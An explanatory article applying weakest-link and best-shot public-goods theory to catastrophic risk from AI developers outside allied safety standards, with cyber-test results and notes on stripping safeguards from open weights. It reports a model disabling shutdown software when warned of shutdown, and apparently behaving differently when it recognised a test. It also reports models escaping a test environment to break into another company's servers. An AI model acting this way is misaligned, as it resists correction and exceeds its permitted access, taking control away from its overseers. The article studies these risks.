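# Weakest-link risk: frontier AI developers outside allied safety standards

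## What does it mean for a developer to be outside allied safety standards?

Weakest-link risk is the danger that remains when most developers of powerful AI systems follow safety rules but a few capable ones do not. Governments in North America, Europe and parts of Asia now write such rules with one another and with their own companies, while Chinese companies build capable models but take no part in writing them. "Allied safety standards" here means the safety rules, commitments and testing practices that the United States, its partners and their developers have agreed among themselves. An outside developer is a company that has models at or near the front of the field but is not bound by those standards. The main ones are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM). The relevant harms are catastrophic, such as a mass-casualty biological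 attack, a large-scale cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 illustrates what being outside allied safety standards means in practice. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the files anyone needs to run a copy, by July 27. On July 23, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had given the model a foothold in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, and completed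 the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not directly carry over to a real company.

No public agreement gave either body power over Moonshot. By contrast, CAISI can examine models from the American developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before public release. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do without them, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar arrangements since 2024. The testers started on Kimi K3 after its launch and ran only some of their cyber tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Moonshot did not have to respond to the findings, and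 TechInformed reported that the company later released the weights under its own licence.

Testing can also come after a model's weights are public. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available for anyone to download on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment three weeks later, on July 8. Sometimes the government causes the delay. American testers examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department writing in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

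### Frontier models, open weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold, and a model can stop qualifying within months as competitors overtake it. GLM-5.2 was near the frontier. CAISI judged it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion of them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. Users can then download the model, train it further for their own purposes, remove its safety controls and run it without any commercial provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*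 (2026) explained. Open weights can still come with conditions. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. But a licence only restrains people who comply with it, and a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. On their own servers, they also run classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers, and monitor for suspicious accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it independently avoids both of these server-based safeguards. The download includes the trained refusals, but users can remove them. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that users who host an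 open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimated that stripping the safeguards from a later Z.ai model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

This weakness comes from the open weights, so an American open-weight model has it too. The two categories overlap because so many Chinese developers publish their weights. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu) and describes open-weight release as their common practice.

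Some specialists think a model's developer is the wrong thing to focus on. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argued in Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on. This reasonably addresses the worry that an American firm's data will end up in China. But owning the server also makes deliberate misuse easier, because nobody is watching what an attacker does on it.

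### What allied safety standards consist of in late 2026

Very few allied safety standards are law. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which applies to European models and to foreign models on the European market. The rest are promises and shared testing methods that have developed since 2023 with little planning.

The body with the widest membership is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped the word "safety" in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's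 founding mission statement set the aim as technical alignment on research, testing and guidance, and the network completed its first best-practice document only in July 2026, as reported in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Members share testing practices, but the network does not license models or forbid their release.

Joint testing by Britain and the United States, as with Kimi K3, is also a shared practice, and a more useful one because it produces results on named models within days. It is new for Chinese models. Just Security notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model on which UK AISI published a standalone assessment, though the institute dates from 2023. A month before that test, CNAS called allied coordination on Chinese AI "limited and ad hoc."

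In 2023 the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code covers such things as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. Companies can choose to describe their compliance in reports that the OECD publishes.

Companies' own safety frameworks are more detailed promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what precautions it will take when a model reaches them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. A California law now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, although the company still chooses most of the content.

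On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies may voluntarily submit a frontier model for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web. Trump called off a signing ceremony for the earlier version in May, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Competition from developers outside allied standards had therefore already helped to soften the rules for American companies.

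On September 29, the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking; have an internal team check that the monitoring works; bring in an outside auditor or evaluator; and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing any problems the other layers find. The accord is not a law. It also does not name a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two signatories could pass quite different tests.

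Some allied developers are not party to every arrangement. The table lists the accord's signatories alongside the companies that NIST and Axios named in May as having CAISI testing agreements.

| Developer | CAISI testing agreement (May 2026) | White House accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed |
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Signed |
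| xAI | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Did not sign |
| Meta | Not named | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not named | Signed |
| Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not named | Did not sign |

These standards therefore often do not strictly bind even the companies inside them. Companies' commitments also change with governments. Fifteen American companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024 (White House, 2024). After the change of president, CAISI renegotiated its testing agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. An inside developer differs from an outside one mostly in that it has said publicly what it will do and, in several cases, lets a government test its model before release. If it breaks its word, customers, journalists and legislators can point to what it promised. Chinese developers have rules and commitments at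 home, but they have given no comparable undertaking to CAISI or UK AISI.

### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about outside developers rests on four claims and a conclusion:

1. The least careful capable developer sets the level of catastrophic risk.
2. Outside developers are capable enough to matter.
3. Their safeguards are weaker than those of allied developers.
4. Allied rules neither reach outside developers nor influence them.
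5. So rules that cover only allied developers leave most of the risk in place.

Premise 1 comes from the economics of public goods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this economics to AI safety, with climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons. A public good is one that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. Economists call some public goods weakest-link goods because they are only as good as the smallest contribution, just as a sea wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch. In AI this would happen through substitution, when a user refused by one model turns to another that will do the task. By contrast, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that what a model does matters more than who built it. Its example is the OpenAI models that escaped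 a sealed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company.

People who accept premise 2 can mean two different things by it. One is that Chinese models are close behind the best American ones, so the capability lag (the time before an ability in the leading model appears in a Chinese one) is short. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so an interested party, wrote in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the openly available one is shrinking. The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and says that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. The other meaning is that Chinese models can already do serious damage, regardless of what American models can do. CNAS argues for judging the risk in these absolute terms. In its test, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading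 models but still completed a network attack, which fits both a sceptical and an alarmed reading. Doubters argue that China lacks the chips to keep up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter export rules and defences against copying could stretch the lag to nine months.

Just Security calls the Chinese record on safeguards "consistently weak" and cites a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But CAISI rated the safeguards and security of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as mixed. It refused fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but apparently resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) better than other Chinese open-weight models. The comparison also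 depends on which safeguards are meant. If only safeguards that still work after a hostile user has downloaded the model count, the relevant difference is between open and closed release, and premise 3 could be true even of a Chinese developer that had carefully trained its model to refuse.

Premise 4 holds that allied safety standards neither bind nor influence developers outside them. The first claim is easier to defend, because the CAISI agreements and the White House accord have no Chinese parties, and NIST cannot make its testing guidelines binding even on American firms. Influence is harder to rule out. A company may copy a rival's precautions, or adopt them to please foreign customers or its own government, without signing anything. Those who reject the premise can point to Z.ai, which held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls,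 according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Taken strictly, premises 1 to 4 support a stronger conclusion than premise 5. If the least careful capable developer alone sets the level of risk, and allied rules do not change that developer, those rules remove none of the risk. Premise 5 uses the word "most" because some catastrophes may not follow the weakest-link pattern. The size of the residual risk, meaning the risk left after a rule has taken full effect on those it binds, then depends on which catastrophes are more likely. It also depends on timing, because dangerous abilities have tended to appear first in closed American models, and UK AISI argues that defenders with access to those models can prepare before the same abilities become available without the safeguards.

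## What do "weakest link" and "best shot" mean?

The claim that the least careful capable developer sets the level of risk depends on how separate efforts combine. Economists long assumed that efforts add up, as when ten households each pay towards street lights and the total determines how much lighting the street gets. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that many shared goods work differently, and he described two other patterns, which he named "weakest-link" and "best-shot".

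Hirshleifer's weakest-link example, which Brooks retells in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander decides how high a dyke to build along their own stretch of coast, and the whole island floods once the sea rises above the lowest dyke. Hirshleifer's best-shot example is a missile defence. Several batteries around a city fire at one incoming warhead, and a single hit saves everyone, so the city's safety depends on its best battery.

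### The formulas and an example

Let x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the efforts of the people or companies involved, and let G be the level of the shared good they all end up with. The three basic formulas are:

- Summation: G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: G = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, gives cuts in greenhouse gases as an example of a summation good. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so every tonne cut counts equally.

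Many real cases fall between these formulas. The economist Todd Sandler has applied them to many regional and global problems, including "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but extra effort by others still helps a little. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original paper, gave a formula for such cases. It is a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest, with the largest weight on the smallest contribution. For three players, weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the weakest-link formula, and weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the sum.

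Suppose three developers, A, B and C, make safety efforts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, where 1.0 is the most careful practice available. The table shows G under each formula and how it changes when one developer raises its effort by 0.1. The last column shows the effect of a rule that binds only A and B and brings both up to 1.0. The weaker-link row uses illustrative weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Formula | G at the start | A does 0.1 more | B does 0.1 more | C does 0.1 more | A and B both reach 1.0 |
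|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Weaker link | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Summation | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 2.30 |
| Best shot | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The formulas use different scales, so only changes within a row are meaningful. The rule on A and B achieves nothing if safety is a weakest-link good. If safety is a best-shot good, the rule achieves everything possible, and C's carelessness doesn't matter because C would have to triple its effort just to match A. The weakest link can also change. If C improves to 0.8, it matches B, and further effort by C alone adds no safety until B improves too.

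Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, put all of these cases into one formula:

G = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β terms are fixed weights, and ρ controls how well one player's effort can substitute for another's. At ρ = 1, with weights of 1, the formula is the ordinary sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum, and as ρ rises towards infinity it approaches the maximum. With ρ = −1 and equal weights of one third, the three developers produce a G of about 0.53. Raising C's effort by 0.1 then adds 0.09 to G, while raising A's by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The dispute over outside developers can therefore be about how much extra effort by the more careful developers still helps if C's effort doesn't change, rather than whether AI safety is a weakest-link good.

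### Why equal players match each other

The formulas also change each player's incentives. Hal Varian worked this out in *System Reliability and Free Riding* for computer systems whose security depends on many programmers and administrators. In his model, a player's payoff is v·P(G) − c·x, where P(G) is the chance that the system holds, v is what the player gains if it does, x is the player's effort and c is the cost of each unit of effort. A player acting alone adds effort until another unit would cost more than it brings in, which is where v·P′(G) = c.

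As an invented example, let P(G) = 2G − G² for levels between 0 and 1, so that each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before, and let effort cost 1 per unit. A player who values safety at v then prefers a level of 1 − 1/(2v). If A, B and C value safety at 5, 2.5 and about 0.71, each acting alone would choose the table's efforts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

In a weakest-link game, any effort A or B makes above C's 0.3 costs money without adding protection, so both cut their effort to 0.3. Varian showed that the player with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. Real developers often keep stronger safeguards than their least careful rival, either because they have other reasons to, such as lawsuits and reputation, or because they do not think the rival's carelessness cancels out their own efforts.

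The outcome is much better when the developers are alike. Three developers who all value safety at 2.5 would each choose a level of 0.8, which is also the best level for the three together. No developer can gain by free riding (enjoying the good while others provide it), because cutting its own effort lowers the level it gets.

But players can also get stuck at a low level. Brooks reproduces a two-player version in which a player gives up 1 to contribute and each player receives 2 if both contribute. Each ends up with 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a player who contributes alone loses 1. Both contributing and neither contributing are stable outcomes, because a player who switches alone does worse. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that every common level from zero up to the lowest of the players' preferred levels is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing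 course alone. A, B and C could all stay at 0.1, each waiting for the others.

Hirshleifer expected players to settle on the highest of these levels, since every player prefers it. The experimental evidence is mixed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that free riding would be least common in weakest-link games and most common in best-shot ones. The results strongly supported this prediction when players moved in turn and could see others' choices, but only partly matched it when players chose at the same time. Cornes and Hartley reviewed later work and concluded that experiments had not supported the idea that players reliably pick the best equilibrium.

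Moving in turn helps because the first player knows that the next one will match it, up to a point. This is an argument for AI developers to announce their precautions publicly. But moving in turn only solves the problem of players waiting for each other. C prefers 0.3, and watching A commit to 0.9 gives it no reason to go higher.

Players may also not know how costly safety is for the others. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is inefficient when players lack this information. A developer that suspects its rivals of spending too little on safety has reason to spend less itself, even if the suspicion is wrong.

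### Why one player supplies a best-shot good

In a best-shot game, duplicated effort is wasted. Varian expects the player with the highest ratio of benefit to cost to supply all the effort while the rest free-ride. In the example, A supplies 0.9, and B and C supply nothing. The result is the same under summation in his model, because A's 0.9 already exceeds the total that B or C would want.

A player other than A may supply the best-shot good, however. Cornes and Hartley note that such games typically have several equilibria. Suppose B has already supplied 0.8. A then has a payoff of 4.8 if it does nothing and only 4.05 if it supplies 0.9 itself, so it supplies nothing. In a best-shot game, the strongest player may wait for somebody else, leaving everyone with a poorer result than it could have provided.

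Whether selfish choices do more harm to weakest-link or best-shot goods depends on how different the players are. With three equal developers who value safety at 2.5, selfish choices already produce the best weakest-link level for the group, but they produce a best-shot level of 0.8 when 0.93 would be best. With the unequal developers A, B and C, the best-shot level is 0.9, close to the ideal 0.94, but the weakest-link level is only 0.3, and the group would do best if all three reached about 0.82. In theory, then, weakest-link goods do well mainly when the players want much the same thing, and people who worry about outside developers assume that they don't.

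### When the strong gain by helping the weak

The gap between 0.3 and 0.82 gives A a reason to help C. If C moved from 0.3 to 0.4, and A and B matched it, A's payoff would rise from 2.25 to 2.80. A could pay the full 0.10 cost of C's extra effort and still gain 0.45. Without the payment, C would not move, because it would lose slightly. Hirshleifer described the range between the two players' preferred levels in a two-player game as one in which one side can gain only at the other's expense, unless one compensates the other.

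In a weakest-link game, A cannot do C's part and can only help C do it, which is why economists have studied weakest-link games in which richer players transfer income to poorer ones. With an ordinary public good, by contrast, paying for someone else's contribution is often no better than making it oneself.

The arithmetic omits some difficulties with such help. A needs a way to check that C did the work it was paid for. C also has a reason to seem less willing than it is, since the most reluctant player receives the money. And a developer may be careless for reasons that money would not change, such as believing that the danger is exaggerated.

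### More players, liability and attackers

Varian also found that when players' costs differ, a summation good tends to improve as more players join, because the newcomers may include someone who can supply it at lower cost. A weakest-link good tends to get worse, because the newcomers may include someone less willing to contribute than any existing player. For illustration, if each developer independently had a one in ten chance of being careless, the chance that at least one was careless would be 27 percent among three developers and 65 percent among ten. When safety is a weakest-link good, the number of capable developers therefore matters as well as their average quality.

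Courts can change the incentives by making somebody pay for a failure. For a summation good, Varian finds that it works to put the whole cost on whoever can prevent the failure most cheaply. For a weakest-link good, everyone has to make an effort, and a player who expects full compensation after a failure has little reason to make one. He shows that a negligence rule works better in this case. Under this rule, a player pays only if it fell short of the court's standard of due care. If B meets the standard, C's best choice is to meet it too. The standard also gives players a common level to aim for, which helps when there are several equilibria.

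Allied safety standards could serve as this kind of due-care level among the companies they cover. But the result requires a court that can make the careless player pay, so it does not apply to a developer outside the court's reach.

Most of this assumes that failures happen by accident, but in security somebody is often trying to cause them. Varian adds a simple model in which an attacker's effort cancels out the defender's. If defence is cheap relative to what the defender stands to lose, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If attack is cheaper relative to its rewards, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps attacking. Safety then depends partly on the cost of an attack, which a careless developer can lower for attackers everywhere.

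### Smallpox and asteroids

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to states. He describes weakest-link goods, such as smallpox eradication, as depending on the states that contribute least. As long as the virus circulated in one country, travellers could carry it to others, so all of them had to keep vaccinating. This gave rich countries a selfish reason to support vaccination in poor ones, even though they had eliminated the disease at home years before the last natural infection, in Somalia in 1977. Polio, which Barrett also discusses, raises the same problem.

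Barrett calls best-shot goods "single best efforts" and describes them as goods that one state or a small group can supply. A single country with a suitable spacecraft could deflect an asteroid for the whole world without the agreement of the states that contributed nothing. A country in the asteroid's path would have a strong reason to act. The capable countries would probably argue over which of them should pay.

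The same threat can fit more than one formula, depending on what people want to achieve. Eradicating smallpox required every country to take part, but a country could protect most of its own people by vaccinating them. Brooks makes a similar objection to the island of Anarchia. He imagines a square island, with sides one unit long, divided in half between two owners. An owner who distrusts his neighbour's dyke can enclose his own land by building another dyke across the middle. He then has to build three units of dyke instead of the two needed for his share of the coast, but he no longer depends on his neighbour. If the neighbour then builds along his own coast, they will have built five units in total, when four would have protected the island.

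This objection is strong. Something is a weakest-link good only if those at risk have no affordable way to protect themselves separately. If they have one, a careless neighbour makes them pay more for protection but does not determine how much they get. Whether countries can protect themselves separately against AI misuse, for instance by repairing vulnerable software, will depend on the danger.

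### AI safety as a global public good

The March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues has sixteen authors, from institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with offices in Beijing and Singapore. It is therefore not a purely Western account, although not all the authors agreed with every point.

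They treat AI safety as several goods. Safe and reliable systems are the most like clean air, because nobody can be kept from benefiting when a catastrophe is avoided. Knowledge about safety is also largely a public good, because a lab that publishes a testing method can still use it. So are institutional practices such as incident response plans, which other organisations can copy. The computing power, research money and specialists needed to produce these goods are different, because they are scarce and whoever has them can keep others from using them.

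The three formulas fit different parts of this work, in their view:

- Shared standards for assessing safety need combined effort, as the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer did.
- Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are a weakest-link matter, because unsafe development in any country could endanger all the others. The comparison is with disease surveillance.
- Research breakthroughs are best-shot goods. One example is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as specified.

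These assignments are plausible, but Blomquist and colleagues only sketch them, and the categories are less distinct than they appear in the list. They warn that shared standards, a summation good, need broad participation because developers might otherwise move to countries with laxer rules, which is a weakest-link problem. Similarly, one laboratory's breakthrough can make a better safeguard available to everyone, but the safeguard protects people only where developers adopt it, and a developer that ignores it may still be the weakest link.

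Blomquist and colleagues largely follow the standard theory on incentives. A company bears the full cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit, so companies left to themselves do too little. Governments may also hold back if they fear that a rival will spend the same money on offensive capabilities. But a few powerful states may gain so much from safety that they provide it whatever others do. The economist Mancur Olson called such actors a "privileged group". The United States could be in this position, like A in the best-shot game, and allied standards written for its own protection could then benefit everyone. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting alone may speed up the race between them, which would cancel some of the benefit.

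They also see a political danger in calling safety a public good. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build the most powerful systems can more easily avoid theirs. Partly for this reason, they see merit in starting with national and regional rules. Nuclear, aviation and food safety all developed this way, and reforms after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States later contributed to international standards.

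The precedents give some support for allied governments acting before China joins them. But a badly maintained aircraft mainly endangers its own passengers and the people below, so a country that regulates its airlines gets most of the benefit at home. National AI rules will bring a similar benefit only against dangers that come mostly from the models they cover.

Weakest-link theory recommends helping the weakest. The best-known difficulty with this remedy in the paper is what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety methods also make AI systems more capable, and some work only on systems that are already advanced. Better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help people oversee the model but also build riskier applications. In the example with A, B and C, raising C's effort to 0.4 made everyone safer because nothing else about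 C changed. If A's help also gives C a more powerful model, C's better safeguards must contain more risk, and the total risk could go up.

The problem is more serious for some kinds of safety work than for others. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can share some work without giving away much capability, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident-handling procedures, and basic controls such as access restrictions and shutdown mechanisms. Separating safety from capability is harder for research on aligning a model with human intentions, methods of supervising systems at scale, and anything that makes a model more reliable, since a more reliable model is also more useful.

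Labels don't reliably distinguish safety research from capability research, because companies sometimes describe an advance in capability as safety work, a practice known as "safety-washing". Companies may also do less safety research if they expect to have to give it away. Blomquist and colleagues suggest passing sensitive methods through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing a method's principles without its technical details.

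## Which catastrophic risks are set by the least careful developer?

No single formula covers all the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon can choose among models, so one careless developer may be enough to provide it. If a system escapes human control, it does so at one developer, and the damage depends on what that system can do. Blomquist and colleagues advise matching the remedy to the problem. Negotiating an international agreement wastes time if individual organisations can solve the problem themselves, and so does pressing individual firms if only countries acting together can solve it.

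The table gives the closest formula for five dangers and for the research meant to reduce them.

| Danger or good | Closest formula | Whose care matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Weakest link, among models capable enough to help | The developer whose model gives attackers the most help |
| Cyber misuse | Weaker link | The same, but defenders can make up for some carelessness |
| Loss of control | The leading developer's effort, then nearly a sum as others catch up | The developer of the most capable system |
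| Theft of weights | Weakest link, among developers that keep leading models secret | The least secure of those developers |
| War or crisis between states | None fits well | Governments and armed forces |
| Safety research and defensive tools | Best shot, where developers adopt the results | Whoever makes the discovery, and everyone who needs to use it |

### Biological misuse

Someone planning a biological attack needs only one model that will help. Let hᵢ be the most help that a determined attacker can get from model i despite its safeguards. The help available to the attacker is then:

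H = max(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

This is the weakest-link formula from the attacker's side, because the model that gives the most help offers the least protection.

Suppose an attack requires level 5 help from an AI model, on an invented scale from 0 to 10. A leading model could give level 9 help, but its safeguards limit a determined attacker to level 2. A mid-range model could give only level 6 help, but its weaker safeguards still allow level 5.5. An old model has no safeguards but can give no more than level 3 help. Only the mid-range model makes the attack possible, so better safeguards on the other two would not prevent it.

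The least careful developer is therefore not always the weakest link, since its model may be too limited to be dangerous. But if the developer of the old model releases a version that reaches level 5, still without safeguards, attackers have two models to choose from, and fixing only one of them no longer prevents the attack.

In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff says he thinks terrorists and rogue states will eventually try to use openly available models to develop biological weapons. He does not estimate how much the models would help them. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. These barriers reduce the risk regardless of what AI developers do, although an attacker can also look for the least careful DNA seller.

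Of the five dangers, biological misuse comes closest to a true weakest-link problem, because infections cross borders and countries have few ways to protect themselves separately against a contagious disease. Brooks's islander, by contrast, could build a second dyke across the middle of Anarchia.

### Cyber misuse

Hackers can also pick whichever model helps them most, so the attacking side follows the same formula. Defence is more mixed. *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022) says that all three basic formulas apply in software security. A program's correctness can depend on the worst programmer, who introduces the bugs. Testing for vulnerabilities depends on the testers' total effort, and the overall design depends on the architect.

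AI developers can help with the testing and the design. If a leading model finds a flaw in a widely used program, a good fix protects everyone who installs it, even against attackers who use another developer's model. Careful developers can therefore offset some of the damage a careless one does, which makes cyber misuse a weaker-link problem. Organisations that install fixes late or run equipment that nobody updates get the least protection.

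*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that a network in which AI agents from many companies work together may be only as secure as its least secure component. If so, compliance by the major companies is not enough, and regulators' usual focus on the largest firms is the wrong strategy. But this argument is about connected agents. It does not cover two developers whose models never interact, even though an attacker can link those models by giving one a request that the other refused.

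### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Operators could probably stop a system that is poor at deceiving people or breaking into computers. The most capable systems could do the most harm, so it matters most how careful their developers are.

In this case, the level of protection equals the safety effort of the leading developer, or G = x_L, where L is the developer with the most capable system. Race models in which the winner's care sets the risk use the same idea. In the earlier example, developers A, B and C made safety efforts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If B leads, the level of protection is 0.8. If C then takes the lead, it drops to 0.3, even though no one has changed their effort. With a best-shot good, it would be 0.9 whoever leads, because only the highest effort counts.

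Under this formula, allied safety standards work well as long as an allied developer leads, because they cover the company whose care matters most and a careless follower adds little danger. The formula also gives the strongest reason to worry that the standards are too weak, since no amount of care by other developers compensates for a careless leader.

However, worrying behaviour also appears in models that do not lead the field. Fangcun AI, a safety-testing group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. The figure fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it could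 behave differently in normal use.

Other developers also catch up with the leader. If systems become dangerous above some level of capability, a careful leader can get past that level safely, but the others will reach it later, each with its own chance of an accident. The leader's care gives governments and companies time before that happens. Whether a careless follower can still cause a catastrophe depends on what they do with that time, such as learning how to detect and stop an uncontrolled system.

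### Theft of weights

Theft of model weights is a risk only for developers that keep them secret. A thief presumably wants the most capable model available and will look for the easiest way to get it, including through cloud providers and contractors that hold copies. Weight security is therefore a weakest-link good among the few developers with leading closed models.

Most of those developers are American, so allied rules can help a great deal here without China's participation. An outside developer's poor security would matter much more if that developer had a closed model better than the American ones.

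Developers still have poor incentives to secure their model weights. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on a survey of 272 experts, notes that weight security, like other safety work, costs the developer money and mostly benefits others. A shared rule helps because it imposes the cost on every allied competitor at once. Preventing theft also limits misuse, since a thief who runs a stolen model can strip out its safeguards.

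### War or crisis between states

Careless developers account for only a small part of the risk that AI leads to war. One government might attack because it fears that another is about to gain a decisive advantage. Automated warning systems might leave leaders too little time to check a false alarm. Both could happen even if every developer had tested its models thoroughly.

The formulas give little guidance on war. War resembles a weakest-link problem in that one reckless government can start it, but restraint by one government can sometimes end a crisis, which is closer to a best-shot good. Much depends on how each side interprets the other's actions.

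Blomquist and colleagues argue that presenting AI safety as a matter of national security attracts attention and money, but can narrow the range of risks governments consider and make international cooperation harder. Rogoff criticises American companies' main argument against regulation, that rules would let China catch up. He argues that the race has no end if China can copy or steal every major breakthrough anyway, and concludes that lasting safety requires some international cooperation, as nuclear arms control did. Rules for allied developers alone do little to address this danger directly.

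### Safety research helps only where developers use it

Because a breakthrough in safety research helps only where developers adopt it, the formula for a danger that the least protected developer determines combines a maximum and a minimum:

G = min(a₁, …, aₙ) × max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here x is the quality of each developer's research, and a is the share of its systems that use the best available method. Suppose the best method has a quality of 0.9. A and B use it on all their systems, but C uses it on only a fifth of its systems. The level of protection is then 0.18. A perfect method would raise the level only to 0.20, while persuading C to double its use of the current method would raise it to 0.36.

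Adoption may be a problem inside allied companies too. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that have been available from the start, but that companies under competitive pressure do not adopt them. It cites a sketch by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which perhaps ten people inside each company are currently trying to implement safety measures. That figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a rule requiring companies to use what they already know would help more than another research breakthrough.

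### The chance of at least one accident

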